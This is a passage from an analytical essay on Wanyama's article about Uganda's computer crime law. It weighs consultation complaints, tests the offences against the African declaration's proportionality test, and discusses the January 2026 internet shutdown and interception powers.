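The call for consultation addresses a complaint by CIPESA and its co-petitioners that Parliament inserted the social media offence without adequate public consultation. The court did not rule on this complaint. A better process would not be enough, however, because Parliament could hold hearings, commission an assessment and still pass the same six offences. Wanyama doesn't say who should carry out the assessments or whether a bad result should stop a bill.

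International standards go further because they limit what a law may contain. Under the 2019 African declaration, restrictions on expression must be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate, which is much the same test that CIPESA and its partners invoked in the digital identity case. A carefully drafted offence of publishing intimate images without consent could probably meet that test, but an offence of sending unsolicited information could not, because it covers harmless messages as well as harmful ones. Wanyama does not apply the standards to particular clauses, but MPs could use them to decide which offences to keep.

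### Shutdowns and surveillance

In the same article, Wanyama describes the computer crime law as part of wider restrictions on Uganda's "digital civic space". He notes that the government shut down the internet for five days during the January 2026 general election. He writes that governments often justify such measures as a defence against disinformation or threats to national security, but apply them so broadly that they endanger free expression.

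He does not examine whether the shutdown was legal. CIPESA (2026) addresses that question in an institutional statement, citing the Uganda Law Society's view that the communications regulator may block services only after a state of emergency is formally declared. No such declaration was in force when the regulator ordered the shutdown two days before the vote.

Wanyama says even less here about surveillance. He lists the Regulation of Interception of Communications Act alongside laws on communications, public order, the army and terrorism, and warns that restrictive laws may return "in different forms". He doesn't say which interception powers he objects to or what safeguards he would add. His later article on digital number plates is much more specific about safeguards.
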